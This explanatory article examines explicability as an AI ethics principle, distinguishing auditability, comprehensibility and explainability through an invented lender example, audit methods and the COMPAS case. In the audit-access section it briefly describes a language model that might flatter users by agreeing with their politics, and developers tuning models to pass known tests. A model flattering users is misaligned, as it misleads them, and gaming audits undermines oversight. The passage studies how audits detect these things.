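# Explicability as a Principle for AI: Auditability, Comprehensibility, Explainability and the Explainable-AI Surveys

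## What does the principle of explicability ask of an AI system?

Explicability is an ethical principle for artificial intelligence (AI). It requires that people be able to find out how an AI system works (intelligibility) and who is responsible for the way it works (accountability). The principle dates from November 2018, when a European committee added it to the four principles of medical ethics. Within a month, an expert group advising the European Commission had included it in draft guidelines for trustworthy AI. Critics have since disputed whether it should be a principle.

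### Trained models and black boxes

Most AI systems today use machine learning. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *A definition of AI* (2018) describes the most widespread kind, supervised learning. Developers supply examples of inputs paired with the right outputs, rather than writing rules, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the system until its outputs match the examples as closely as possible. This produces a trained model, a calculation that turns inputs into an output, which the developers then test on examples they left out of training. Each item of input is called a feature. A lender might train a model on its past loans, with debts and payment records as the features and repayment as the outcome to predict.

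Consider an invented lender whose model has only two features:

Score = 80 − 30D − 10M − 20DM

D is 1 if the applicant has high debt and 0 if not. M is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 if not. An applicant needs a score of 60 to get a loan.

| High debt (D) | Missed payment (M) | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | loan |
| 0 | 1 | 70 | loan |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | refusal |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | refusal |

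An applicant with high debt and a missed payment scores 20, and the lender refuses the loan. The last term of the formula, 20DM, applies only when the applicant has both problems. A missed payment lowers the score by 10 points for someone with low debt and by 30 points for someone with high debt, so even here no single number describes how much a missed payment matters.

Still, anyone can work through this model with a pencil, while a neural network is much harder to follow. It consists of many small processing units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights, adds them up, transforms the sum and passes it on. A weight in the middle of the network multiplies a quantity that is already a blend of many features, so nobody can label that weight "debt" or "missed payment". Training selects the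 weights for a small error on the examples, and nothing makes them match concepts that people use. Two yes-or-no features give four possible combinations, which fit in a small table, but a hundred give more than 10^30, which is too many to list.

A developer can print out every weight of a large network and still not know why it refused a particular request. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) describes putting the numbers found in training into human terms as the problem that interpretability research exists to solve. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), attempts to reconstruct the computations inside networks had covered only toy models and small parts of larger ones.

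Such a system is usually called a black box. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) applies the term to any system whose internal logic is hidden from the user, whether by secrecy or by complexity. One of its cases is COMPAS, a score that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, and whose maker kept the model as a trade secret. The lender's formula would also be a black box if the lender refused to publish it. Publishing it would be enough to reveal its logic, because it has only two features, but a large network would still be too complex to understand after publication.

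Good test results do not solve the problem. Guidotti and colleagues describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a rule that fails when a husky is photographed in snow. They also cite a comparison of 500,000 credit records in which three American credit bureaus gave 29% of consumers scores that differed by at least fifty points. They conclude that either the three scoring systems had different, undisclosed biases or the scores were highly arbitrary, but consumers had no way to tell which.

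### The fifth principle

By 2018 there was no shortage of ethical principles for AI. AI4People, a European forum on the social impact of the technology, set out to consolidate them. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, chaired its scientific committee of twelve experts. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, compared six existing sets:

- the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference;
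- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI;
- the general principles in *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE;
- a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission;
- five principles from a committee of the UK House of Lords;
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups.

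Together, these six sets yielded 47 principles. In a footnote to *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) disclose that they left out five of Asilomar's 23 principles as matters of research practice and kept only three of the Partnership's eight tenets. They also concede that all six sets came from initiatives with global scope or from western liberal democracies.

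The committee then compared the 47 principles with the four commonly used in bioethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (let people decide for themselves) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). Most of them fitted, but none of the four covered a recurring demand to understand AI's decision-making and to hold someone to account for it. The six documents had no common word for this demand. The House of Lords committee wrote of "intelligibility", the Asilomar signatories of "transparency", and the Partnership of systems that are "understandable and interpretable". The 2018 article cites the European Group on Ethics statement for "accountability", while the 2019 article cites the same statement for "transparency". Neither article quotes any term from the Montreal declaration, though the later one credits it with all five principles.

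Floridi and colleagues named the missing principle explicability and defined it as both intelligibility (an answer to "how does it work?") and accountability (an answer to "who is responsible for the way it works?").

They argue that medicine could manage without a principle of explicability because it is clear in bioethics who is the doctor and who is the patient. With AI, people may be either, depending on the circumstances, and the two positions are very unequal. A small fraction of humanity designs systems that change the daily lives of nearly everyone else, and the workings of those systems are often invisible or unintelligible to all but the most expert observers. In their view, the terms of that relationship therefore need to be clear to an ordinary person. Floridi and Cowls later specified two audiences for intelligibility: non-experts, such as patients or business customers, and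 experts, such as product designers or engineers. An explanation that the lender's engineers understand may therefore still be unclear to the applicant.

The committee gave explicability a supporting role. It is there to make the other four principles workable:

- **Beneficence and non-maleficence.** To know whether AI does good or harm, people must be able to understand the effects it actually has on society, and in which ways it has them.
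- **Autonomy.** Handing a decision to a machine is itself a decision. People can make it properly only if they know how the machine would act in their place.
- **Justice.** When something goes wrong, the people and organisations behind the system must answer for it, and that requires some understanding of why it went wrong.

These arguments require different kinds of knowledge. The lender's records would show how many applicants it refused from each district and how many borrowers later defaulted, which is much of the knowledge needed for beneficence and non-maleficence. Autonomy requires a forecast of the model's behaviour, which extensive testing might supply. Only the argument from justice depends directly on knowing why a particular outcome occurred. Most of the reasons given for asking "How does it work?" therefore don't require a full answer, so someone could serve much of the principle's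 purpose without examining the model's internal workings.

The committee's recommendations also concern institutions at least as much as explanations. It wanted individuals to be able to obtain a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" of how a socially significant decision was made, with frameworks specific to each industry. But it also wanted procedures for courts to scrutinise algorithmic decisions, audits to detect unfair bias, and a redress process that assigns responsibility to named people or organisations, perhaps with an "AI ombudsperson" to ensure that allegedly unfair systems are audited. Where disclosure would be too dangerous, for example to national security, it suggested technical substitutes such as zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

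### The European wording

The European Commission set up its 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) appeared on 18 December, less than a month after the AI4People article, and adopted the article's five principles, with acknowledgement. Floridi chaired AI4People and sat on the expert group, so the agreement between the two texts does not independently confirm that five is the right number.

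Under the heading "Operate transparently", the draft divides explicability into two kinds of transparency. Technological transparency means that AI systems must be "auditable, comprehensible and intelligible" to people with varying levels of expertise. Business-model transparency means that people know the intentions of a system's developers and deployers. The loan applicant, for example, would know whether the lender built its score to predict missed repayments or to find its most profitable customers. The draft also makes explicability a precondition of informed consent and allows individuals and groups to request evidence of the parameters and instructions behind a decision.

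Footnote 14 explains "auditable" as covering both "an IT audit of the algorithm" and "a procedural audit of the data supply chain". The second audit can catch errors that the first would miss. Suppose a credit bureau had wrongly recorded the applicant's debt as high. The formula would run correctly and an audit of the algorithm would find nothing, but the refusal would still be a mistake, because the correct score is 70.

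In footnote 15, the High-Level Expert Group on AI notes that other writers normally use the word "explainability" instead of "explicability", and it credits Floridi's article with a concept that refers to both "intelligibility" and "explainability". Floridi's article actually pairs intelligibility with accountability. The footnote mentions accountability as a need that the concept captures, but not as one of its two parts. This looks like a slip, and the main text still requires accountability measures. The difference still matters because intelligibility and explainability both concern understanding, and a lender could provide both without identifying anyone who is responsible for refusing a loan.

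The draft drew more than 500 comments in a six-week consultation. One respondent, Loi, in *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, doubted that transparency is central to trust, since trusting someone partly means relying on them without checking. The final version, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page dates to 8 April 2019, has four principles instead of five: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It dropped beneficence. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, lists the inclusion of beneficence among the most controversial points.

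Its content had changed, however. The final guidelines call for decisions to be explainable "to the extent possible" to the people they affect, but accept that with some "black box" systems nobody can explain a particular output. In those cases the guidelines instead provide for traceability (records from which someone can reconstruct the data and steps behind a decision), auditability, and open communication about what the system can and cannot do. Auditability had been one of three requirements in December, alongside comprehensibility and intelligibility, and in April it also became a fallback when no explanation is possible.

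The group also divided the principle between two of its seven practical requirements. According to Smuha, transparency comprises traceability, explainability and communication, while accountability comprises auditability, the reporting of negative impacts, trade-offs and redress. Understanding therefore falls mostly under transparency and answerability under accountability, which restores the division that footnote 15 had blurred. The group's mandate was for voluntary guidelines, so neither the principle nor the requirements were binding. It followed the guidelines with a self-assessment checklist in July 2020. Duties that a court can enforce come from separate legislation.

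How much the final wording helps an applicant depends on the kind of model the lender chose. With the two-feature formula, the lender can explain the score, so it owes the applicant an explanation. High debt and a missed payment together brought the score down to 20, and a loan needs 60. If the lender replaces the formula with a large neural network and can no longer give the reason for a score, it can instead keep a log of the input data, let an outsider inspect the system, and publish its error rate. The applicant might learn from the log that the debt record was wrong, which could be more useful than any explanation. If the record was right, though, the applicant gets some assurance that the system was in order but doesn't learn what to change before applying again.

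## How do auditability, comprehensibility and explainability differ?

The April 2019 guidelines let developers fall back on auditability when nobody can explain an output. This only makes sense if a system can be auditable without being explainable. This is possible because different people need these properties for different purposes.

| Property | Who needs it | What they need | Question | Success |
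|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditability | Someone independent of the developer, such as an auditor, regulator or court | Records of the data, design and decisions, access for testing, and a standard to check against | Does the system meet the standard? | They reach a verdict that the evidence supports |
| Comprehensibility | Someone who works with the model, such as a developer or loan officer | The model itself, in a form they can follow | How does the model turn inputs into outputs? | They can work out the output for a new case |
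| Explainability | Someone who relies on an output or lives with its effects, such as a loan applicant | Reasons in terms they know | Why did the model produce this output? | They understand the reasons, and the reasons are accurate |

### What each property requires

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as a system's capacity to be evaluated systematically and independently against predefined standards. Their definition covers how a company develops, tests, deploys and maintains the system, as well as the system itself. Auditors therefore need documentation, logs, and data that they can trace to its source.

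A lender with a very simple formula can still fail to be auditable. If it kept no record of the debt figures it used last year, nobody can check last year's refusals. It can't create the records afterwards, since a program logs only the events its developers chose in advance. The auditor also needs a standard. She can measure how much more often the lender refuses applicants from one district than from another, but she can't judge whether the gap is a failure unless somebody has set a limit.

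Comprehensibility depends on the reader as well as the model. One test is whether a person can run the model in their head, which Zachary Lipton calls simulatability. The legal scholars Selbst and Barocas, quoted by Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), consider this a "remarkably flat" notion of understanding but a minimum for any richer one. A loan officer can calculate any score from the lender's formula and still not know why high debt and a missed payment together should count against an applicant more than the sum of their separate effects.

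Testing readers takes time, so researchers often measure the size of the model instead. Guidotti and colleagues give the depth of a decision tree (a branching series of tests) and the number of rules as examples. None of the work they surveyed included real experiments on how long people take to understand an explanation. Size is a rough guide because, as Guidotti and colleagues point out, domain experts may prefer a larger, more sophisticated model, and someone facing an imminent disaster has less time to read than someone processing a loan.

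For explainability, Beaudouin and colleagues' glossary includes a test from Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2017). An explanation should answer at least one of these questions:

- Which factors counted most?
- Would the outcome have been different if one particular factor had been different?
- Why did two people in much the same position get different results?

The lender can answer all these questions for the applicant with high debt and a missed payment. Debt was the main factor. With low debt, the applicant would have scored 70, enough for a loan. Without the missed payment, the score would have been 50, and the lender would still have refused. Another applicant with a missed payment got a loan because his debt was low.

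If the lender's letter mentioned only the missed payment, the applicant would easily understand the reason but fix the wrong problem. Guidotti and colleagues rule out such a letter by requiring an explanation to be both comprehensible to people and an accurate proxy for the decision maker.

The right amount of detail also varies with the audience. Beaudouin and colleagues use the example of a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. Engineers who investigate the failure need a detailed record of the car's decision-making. That record would overwhelm the driver, who only needs to know that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist, so that she can brake.

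### Disputes over the words

Many researchers use these words differently. Guidotti and colleagues define interpretability as the ability to explain something or give its meaning in terms a human can understand, and they treat comprehensibility as a synonym. Beaudouin and colleagues use interpretability and explainability interchangeably, and observe that data scientists prefer the first word while most policy documents use the second. In the abstract of their 2018 survey, *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, Adadi and Berrada complain that AI systems "lack transparency" and then that nobody can directly explain them, without distinguishing the two complaints.

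Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, object to using interpretability and explainability interchangeably. They describe interpretability as passive, meaning the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as active, meaning anything a model does to clarify its workings. Comprehensibility is a third concept, a learning algorithm's ability to represent what it has learned in a form people can understand. They trace it to Michalski, who wanted a program's results to resemble the descriptions a human expert might write.

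However, they blur the main distinction in their own list by also defining interpretability as an "ability to explain", which sounds as active as explainability. They more usefully insist that explainability always refers to a particular audience, since reasons that are clear to an engineer may mean nothing to an applicant.

Writers also disagree about what has these properties and how they relate. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues attribute comprehensibility to the learning algorithm and interpretability to the model, while Zerilli (2022) treats interpretability as a property of explanations, not of systems. Beaudouin and colleagues treat explainability as part of transparency, although Waltl and Vogl (2018), whom they cite, treat transparency as part of explainability. For auditability, Beaudouin and colleagues' glossary has only a dictionary definition of "audit".

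In *The Need for Standardised Explainability*, Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues (2020) associate interpretability with how a model behaves, auditability with whether it behaves as expected, and explainability with how it reaches every decision. They present these as levels of understanding, with explainability as the most demanding. These distinctions are helpful, but auditability doesn't fit the ranking, because an auditor who compares refusals across districts can learn whether the lender's model behaves as expected on that point without understanding the model at all.

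Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, see no consensus even on what counts as an explanation, and they recommend definitions that state the purpose and the audience. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77% proposed a new method but only 11% formally defined any goal of explainability. The percentages are approximate, because the model matched the researchers' own answers in 88% of a sample of 25, but classification errors wouldn't explain so wide a gap. Explicability also has several meanings in European and French legal texts, according to Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022) in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*.

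From here on, "comprehensibility" refers to what a person can understand by examining the model itself, and "explainability" refers to the reasons someone can give about the model or its outputs. "Interpretable" describes a model simple enough to read directly. This usage departs from that of Guidotti and colleagues, but it separates problems that have different remedies. If a model is incomprehensible, the lender has to replace it with a simpler one. If applicants lack reasons, a separate explanation procedure may be enough. If auditors can't do their work, the lender has to keep records and grant access. If one word covered the first two problems, a lender could respond to a demand for a comprehensible model by sending applicants letters explaining its decisions.

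### Transparency and understanding

Transparency is the availability of information about a system, whether or not anyone can understand it. Beaudouin and colleagues note that a company can provide it by releasing information as it stands, and that someone may then have to make that information comprehensible. If the lender published every weight of a large neural network, the network would be transparent in this sense, but the applicant would not understand it any better. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues wouldn't call the network transparent, because they reserve the word for models that people can understand without help.

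Even writers who equate transparency with disclosure disagree about how much a developer must disclose. The OECD says transparency doesn't usually include sharing specific code or datasets. The legal scholars Coglianese and Lehr, cited in the same glossary, include both in the information that a government using machine learning could release.

Disclosure removes secrecy as a source of opacity, but it doesn't make a system less complex. Burrell (2016), whom Beaudouin and colleagues also quote, lists a third source of opacity, the specialist skill needed to read code. An expert adviser can make up for an applicant's lack of that skill, but even an expert can't follow the calculations of a large network.

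Explanation does not require disclosure. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare it to asking a person for their reasons, which doesn't require a record of the signals in that person's neurons. The lender could therefore tell an applicant that they would have received the loan with less debt, while keeping its model secret.

### Explicability as a technical specification

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and information technology, treats "explicability" and "explainability" as interchangeable in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025). Its "explicability" is therefore narrower than the ethical principle of the same name. ETSI prefers the word because "explainability" is not common in British English.

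It then defines them separately. Following an international standard, it defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. Explicability is the property of an action "to be able to be accounted for or understood", or more crudely, "show your working". Transparency means an action is open to inspection and has no hidden properties.

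Most of what ETSI then requires is documentation. Under "static explicability", developers must state:

- the purpose of the system and the role of AI in it;
- where the data comes from and how they verify its source;
- what each source of data is for;
- who is liable for correcting errors in each part.

ETSI also strongly recommends that they describe how they checked the quality of the data. The intended reader is a layperson, and one of the examples is a garden camera trained to recognise cats, dogs, foxes and badgers. A layperson can understand what the camera is for and where its training images came from. They can also test it by getting a dog to walk past, or by checking that it doesn't mistake a deer for one of the four animals, but they don't learn anything about how it tells a fox from a dog.

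"Run-time explicability" adds evidence from the system in operation. Developers must specify which events the system logs, and each entry should include the time, the software versions, the hardware and the data involved. ETSI doesn't require a detailed record of every decision, because that could overload a fast system. It mentions researchers' explanation methods as a complement to these measures.

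A lender could supply everything on these lists for a neural network that nobody understands. ETSI wants the rationale for a decision to be clear, but none of its log items records how heavily an applicant's debt weighed in a refusal. ETSI's version of explicability is therefore closest to auditability. It also includes a named liable party, which covers some of the accountability that AI4People wanted. ETSI reduces the demand for intelligibility to understanding the system's purpose, data and main processing steps.

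### Four versions of the lender

The differences are easier to see if the invented lender changes its model and its policy on access.

In the first version, it uses the two-feature formula as a secret scorecard. Its staff can calculate any score by hand, so the model is comprehensible to them. They could also explain each refusal, but choose not to. Outsiders can't inspect the formula or the records behind it.

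Verma and colleagues use COMPAS, a reoffending score whose maker kept its formula secret, as their example of "auditability gone wrong", because defendants and independent experts could not fully audit the basis of a score. In 2016 journalists were still able to compare COMPAS scores with later outcomes. They found that the tool labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants who did not reoffend. The company disputed the claim of bias, and outsiders could not examine the formula. Auditability therefore comes in degrees, and secrecy limits an audit to what outsiders can infer from results.

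Next, the lender switches to a large neural network but keeps full logs and lets independent testers submit as many invented applications as they like. Nobody can follow the network's calculations, and applicants receive no reasons. The system is still auditable because testers can trace the data and compare the decisions with a standard. Verma and colleagues allow for this case when they define auditability "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". Access can also be limited to auditors. ETSI suggests that a system classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act should be fully open "at least to the assessors".

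The third version of the lender uses the same network but closes it to outsiders. It sends each rejected applicant a letter of reasons generated by a separate procedure. The applicant has an explanation, possibly a good one, but the lender's staff can't confirm it by reading the network, and outsiders can't test it. If the stated reason was debt, an applicant might discover that it was wrong only after paying off the debt and being refused again.

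Finally, the lender publishes the network's weights and nothing else. Outsiders can run the network on invented applicants, which allows a partial audit, but they can't check whether the lender entered the right data for real applicants.

| Version | Comprehensible? | Explained to applicants? | Auditable by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret scorecard | Yes, to the lender's staff | No, although the lender could explain it | No, apart from what results reveal |
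| Network with full logs and tester access | No | No | Yes |
| Closed network with reason letters | No | Yes, if the letters are accurate | No, apart from what results reveal |
| Network with published weights only | No | No | In part: its behaviour, but not the lender's records |

### How each property helps the others

A comprehensible model makes explainability and auditability easier to provide. The lender can read accurate reasons directly off the formula, and an auditor with access can examine the rule itself instead of inferring it from a sample of decisions. She still needs the records, because a correct formula gives a wrong score if someone entered the debt incorrectly.

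Explanations also help auditors, mainly by showing them where to look. Verma and colleagues describe transparency and explainability as critical contributors to an effective audit, and list the opacity of black-box models among the main technical obstacles. This fits their definition, since an audit can be possible without explanations but much harder. Suppose the lender's network uses a hundred features and an explanation method indicates that the applicant's postcode has a large influence. The auditor shouldn't treat that as a finding, but she can test it by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in postcode and counting how often the decision changes. Without the explanation, she might have spent her time on other features.

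Audits can also check explanations. The auditor could take 500 logged refusals that the lender blamed on high debt, rerun each application with only the debt lowered, and count how many are approved. If most were still refused, the letters would have misled anyone who paid off a debt in the hope of getting a loan. The applicants couldn't run this test because each has only one letter and no access to the network.

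None of this makes anyone accountable for the result. The Royal Society's *AI and interpretability policy briefing* warns that in some cases an explanation is necessary but may not be enough for effective accountability. Beaudouin and colleagues treat explainability, traceability and auditability as inputs to accountability. If the auditor finds the letters misleading, someone at the lender has to correct them and reconsider the refusals, which is why ETSI's templates include a space to name the liable party.

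## What can an audit establish without an explanation?

An auditor can discover that a lender approves far fewer applicants from one district than from another, or that its debt records are wrong, without knowing how its model calculates a score. Discovering why approvals differ between the districts is harder. Records and further tests are sometimes enough, but sometimes the auditor has to look inside the model.

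### The steps of an audit

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed a procedure for companies that audit their own AI systems before launch. The team, mostly from Google, borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where auditors rely heavily on written records. Their five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. For the invented lender, the work comes down to seven steps:

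1. Set the standard, such as a limit on how far approval rates may differ between districts.
2. Fix the scope: which loan product, which months and which groups of applicants.
3. Arrange access to the model, the records and the staff who built the system.
4. Collect the evidence, including past decisions, a description of the training data and the results of earlier tests.
5. Run tests, starting with the failures that are most likely and would do the most harm.
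6. Compare the results with the standard and write up the findings.
7. Agree on a remedy, which may be to retrain the model, change the product around it or abandon it.

Raji and colleagues use failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering, to decide what to test. The auditors list the ways a system could fail, then rate each by likelihood and severity. The paper illustrates this with two invented products, and auditors could reach a conclusion about each without explaining any of its outputs. The first is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. It could fail people with autism, or people from cultures with different norms about smiling, and the remedy might be more varied training photos and a way to switch the feature off. The second is a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could leave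 a child dead, so the auditors might recommend stopping the project.

Raji and colleagues ask how close to equal a system's performance across groups must be to be acceptable, but they don't give a figure, which leaves a gap in the first step of the procedure. They suggest the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering.

### Auditing the algorithm and auditing the data

The European expert group's draft guidelines asked for an IT audit of the algorithm and a procedural audit of the data supply chain. At the lender, the IT audit would check that the model in use is the version the lender tested, that the same application always gets the same score, and that error rates are similar across groups. The procedural audit would trace the debt figure back from the lender's database to the credit bureau and then to the bank that reported the debt, and establish who entered and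 checked it at each stage.

The procedural audit is often the harder to carry out. Raji and colleagues warn that the origin of large datasets can be difficult to trace and that documents may be scattered across teams or missing. Auditors sometimes have to write the missing ones themselves. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documentation as optional and time-consuming, partly because they work on several projects at once.

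### A gap between two districts

Suppose 1,000 people from Northside and 1,000 from Southside apply to the lender. It approves 600 from Northside and 420 from Southside, so the approval rates are 60% and 42%. The ratio of Southside's rate to Northside's is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

Under a rule of thumb in American employment practice, a group's selection rate is a sign of possible discrimination if it is less than 0.80 of the most successful group's rate. Southside would need 480 approvals to reach 0.80, 60 more than it got. The rule was made for hiring and for groups such as races and sexes, so it applies to loans and districts only by analogy. Its legal basis is also disputed. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a federal memo from June 2026 which argues that enforcement based on unequal outcomes contradicts Title VII, the main US law against discrimination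 at work.

The gap is too large to be a fluke. If the lender approved both districts at the same underlying rate, samples of this size would typically differ by about two percentage points, and these differ by 18. But at least three different causes would produce exactly the same figures:

- The lender uses its two-feature formula, which approves everyone with low debt and refuses everyone with high debt. In Northside 600 applicants have low debt, and in Southside only 420 do.
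- The lender uses a neural network that lowers the score of anyone with a Southside postcode.
- The lender uses the formula, and 600 applicants in each district have low debt, but the credit bureau wrongly recorded 180 of those in Southside as having high debt.

The auditor can't use the approval counts to tell these apart, but she can submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the postcode. The formula doesn't use postcodes, so its decisions wouldn't change, while the network would approve some applicants only when they appear to live in Northside. Passing this test wouldn't fully clear a network, because it might respond to another feature that correlates with the district, such as the applicant's bank branch.

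To detect the bureau's mistake, she could pick 50 refused Southside applicants at random and compare the recorded debt with their loan statements. The bureau's errors account for 180 of the 580 refusals, so she should expect to find about 16 in her sample. She would then have found the cause of the gap from records alone. The paired applications, by contrast, show what would have changed a decision, which is already a simple form of explanation.

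The ratio gives a refused Southside resident a good reason to ask for a review, but it doesn't predict the result. If the formula is working on correct data, she has high debt and would have been refused in Northside too. If the bureau made mistakes, there is a 31% chance that her refusal was wrongful, and she can only find out from her own file. If the network penalises her postcode, someone has to rerun her application with a different postcode to see whether that changes the decision.

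Whether the lender passes also depends on the standard. If the standard is a ratio of at least 0.80, the lender fails whatever the cause. If the standard is that people with the same finances must get the same decision, the lender passes when it applies the formula to correct data and fails in the other two cases.

### What more access reveals

How much an auditor can find out depends on what the developer lets her see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The last column of the table applies them to the lender's network.

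| Access | What the auditor receives | What she could do at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs she chooses | Measure gaps and submit paired applications |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Notice that a postcode shifts the probability even when the decision stays the same |
| White-box | The weights, the numbers passing between units, and the ability to retrain the model | Search systematically for inputs that cause failures, and check whether the network encodes an applicant's district |
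| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Trace a gap to a dataset or a design decision |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three kinds, so an auditor could have full access to the training data and none to the model. She would need outside-the-box access to catch the bureau's mistake, because even full access to the weights would not reveal it.

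Casper and colleagues object to black-box audits mainly because such audits can prove that a failure exists but can't prove that none does. If an application has a hundred yes-or-no features, the auditor can't try every combination and has to guess which ones matter. A system may also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its internal workings are biased, and a developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the model to pass them.

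Casper and colleagues illustrate what white-box access adds with a language model that might flatter its users by agreeing with their politics. Without that access, an auditor can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't do this. With it, she can train a second program to guess from the model's internal numbers whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably has no record of the user's politics to act on. This is stronger evidence than the harmless conversations, but it isn't proof, because the second program may have missed something. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled up a thorough analysis to large models.

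*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, treating it as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works for any kind of model, and the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. The two papers are compatible, because an auditor can produce the Northside and Southside figures from outputs and records alone but would need much more to assure anyone that the network never uses an applicant's district.

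Developers usually object that an auditor with deeper access might leak the model. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their tests on the developer's own servers without being able to copy the weights, or work on site under a confidentiality agreement. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Unless the law requires access, though, developers have strong incentives to limit what auditors see. As of early 2024, the publicly known voluntary external audits of leading models relied mainly on black-box access.

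### Who does the auditing

Auditors who are more independent of a company tend to have less access to its systems. A company's own auditors can read the training data, interview the engineers, and stop a product before it reaches anyone. Outside auditors often have only the model's outputs, and they often arrive after the system has affected people.

Internal auditors work for the organisation they are judging. Raji and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to be objective, and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. Verma and colleagues add that outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. Raji and colleagues therefore see internal audits as a complement to external ones. The internal team can produce the documents that an outside auditor later needs.

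Financial auditing is one model for keeping outside auditors both well informed and independent. According to Casper and colleagues, American law gives financial auditors privileged access to a company's books but restricts their conflicts of interest, and a public board sets common standards for their work. If the lender were paying its own auditor, she would need similar protection.

### The COMPAS audit

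The news organisation ProPublica carried out the best-known external audit of an algorithm in 2016, without access to the model. It examined COMPAS, Northpointe's secret algorithm for scoring people's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

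ProPublica counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. For the defendants it could follow for long enough, it found these results:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
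| Had a higher-risk score and did reoffend | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. In *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant, Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion. It argued for predictive parity, under which a higher-risk score should be right about equally often for both groups. The third row shows that COMPAS nearly met this standard.

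Both sides were describing the same scores, and their figures are consistent. The false positive rate (the share of people who don't reoffend but get a higher-risk score) follows from three other quantities:

False positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV is the share of people with higher-risk scores who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk score. In ProPublica's data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had a PPV of 63% and an FNR of 28% for both groups, its false positive rate would still have been 45% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't equalise PPV, FNR and the false positive rate all at once. An audit can measure all three, but someone has to decide which one is the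 standard.

ProPublica also tried to isolate the effect of race with a statistical model that held age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending constant. It found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue that this result depended on a wrong assumption about how COMPAS uses age.

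According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, each additional year of age lowers the COMPAS score by a fixed amount. Rudin and colleagues plotted scores against age and looked at the lowest score for each age, which should belong to people with little or no criminal history. If the guide were right, those lowest points would form a straight line, but they form a curve. After subtracting that curve from the scores, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. They also showed that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition.

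This criticism seriously weakens ProPublica's claim about the cause of the disparity. The disparity remains, because the error rates in the table come from counts of what happened and don't depend on any assumption about age. But they depend on the data, and Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the two-year datasets.

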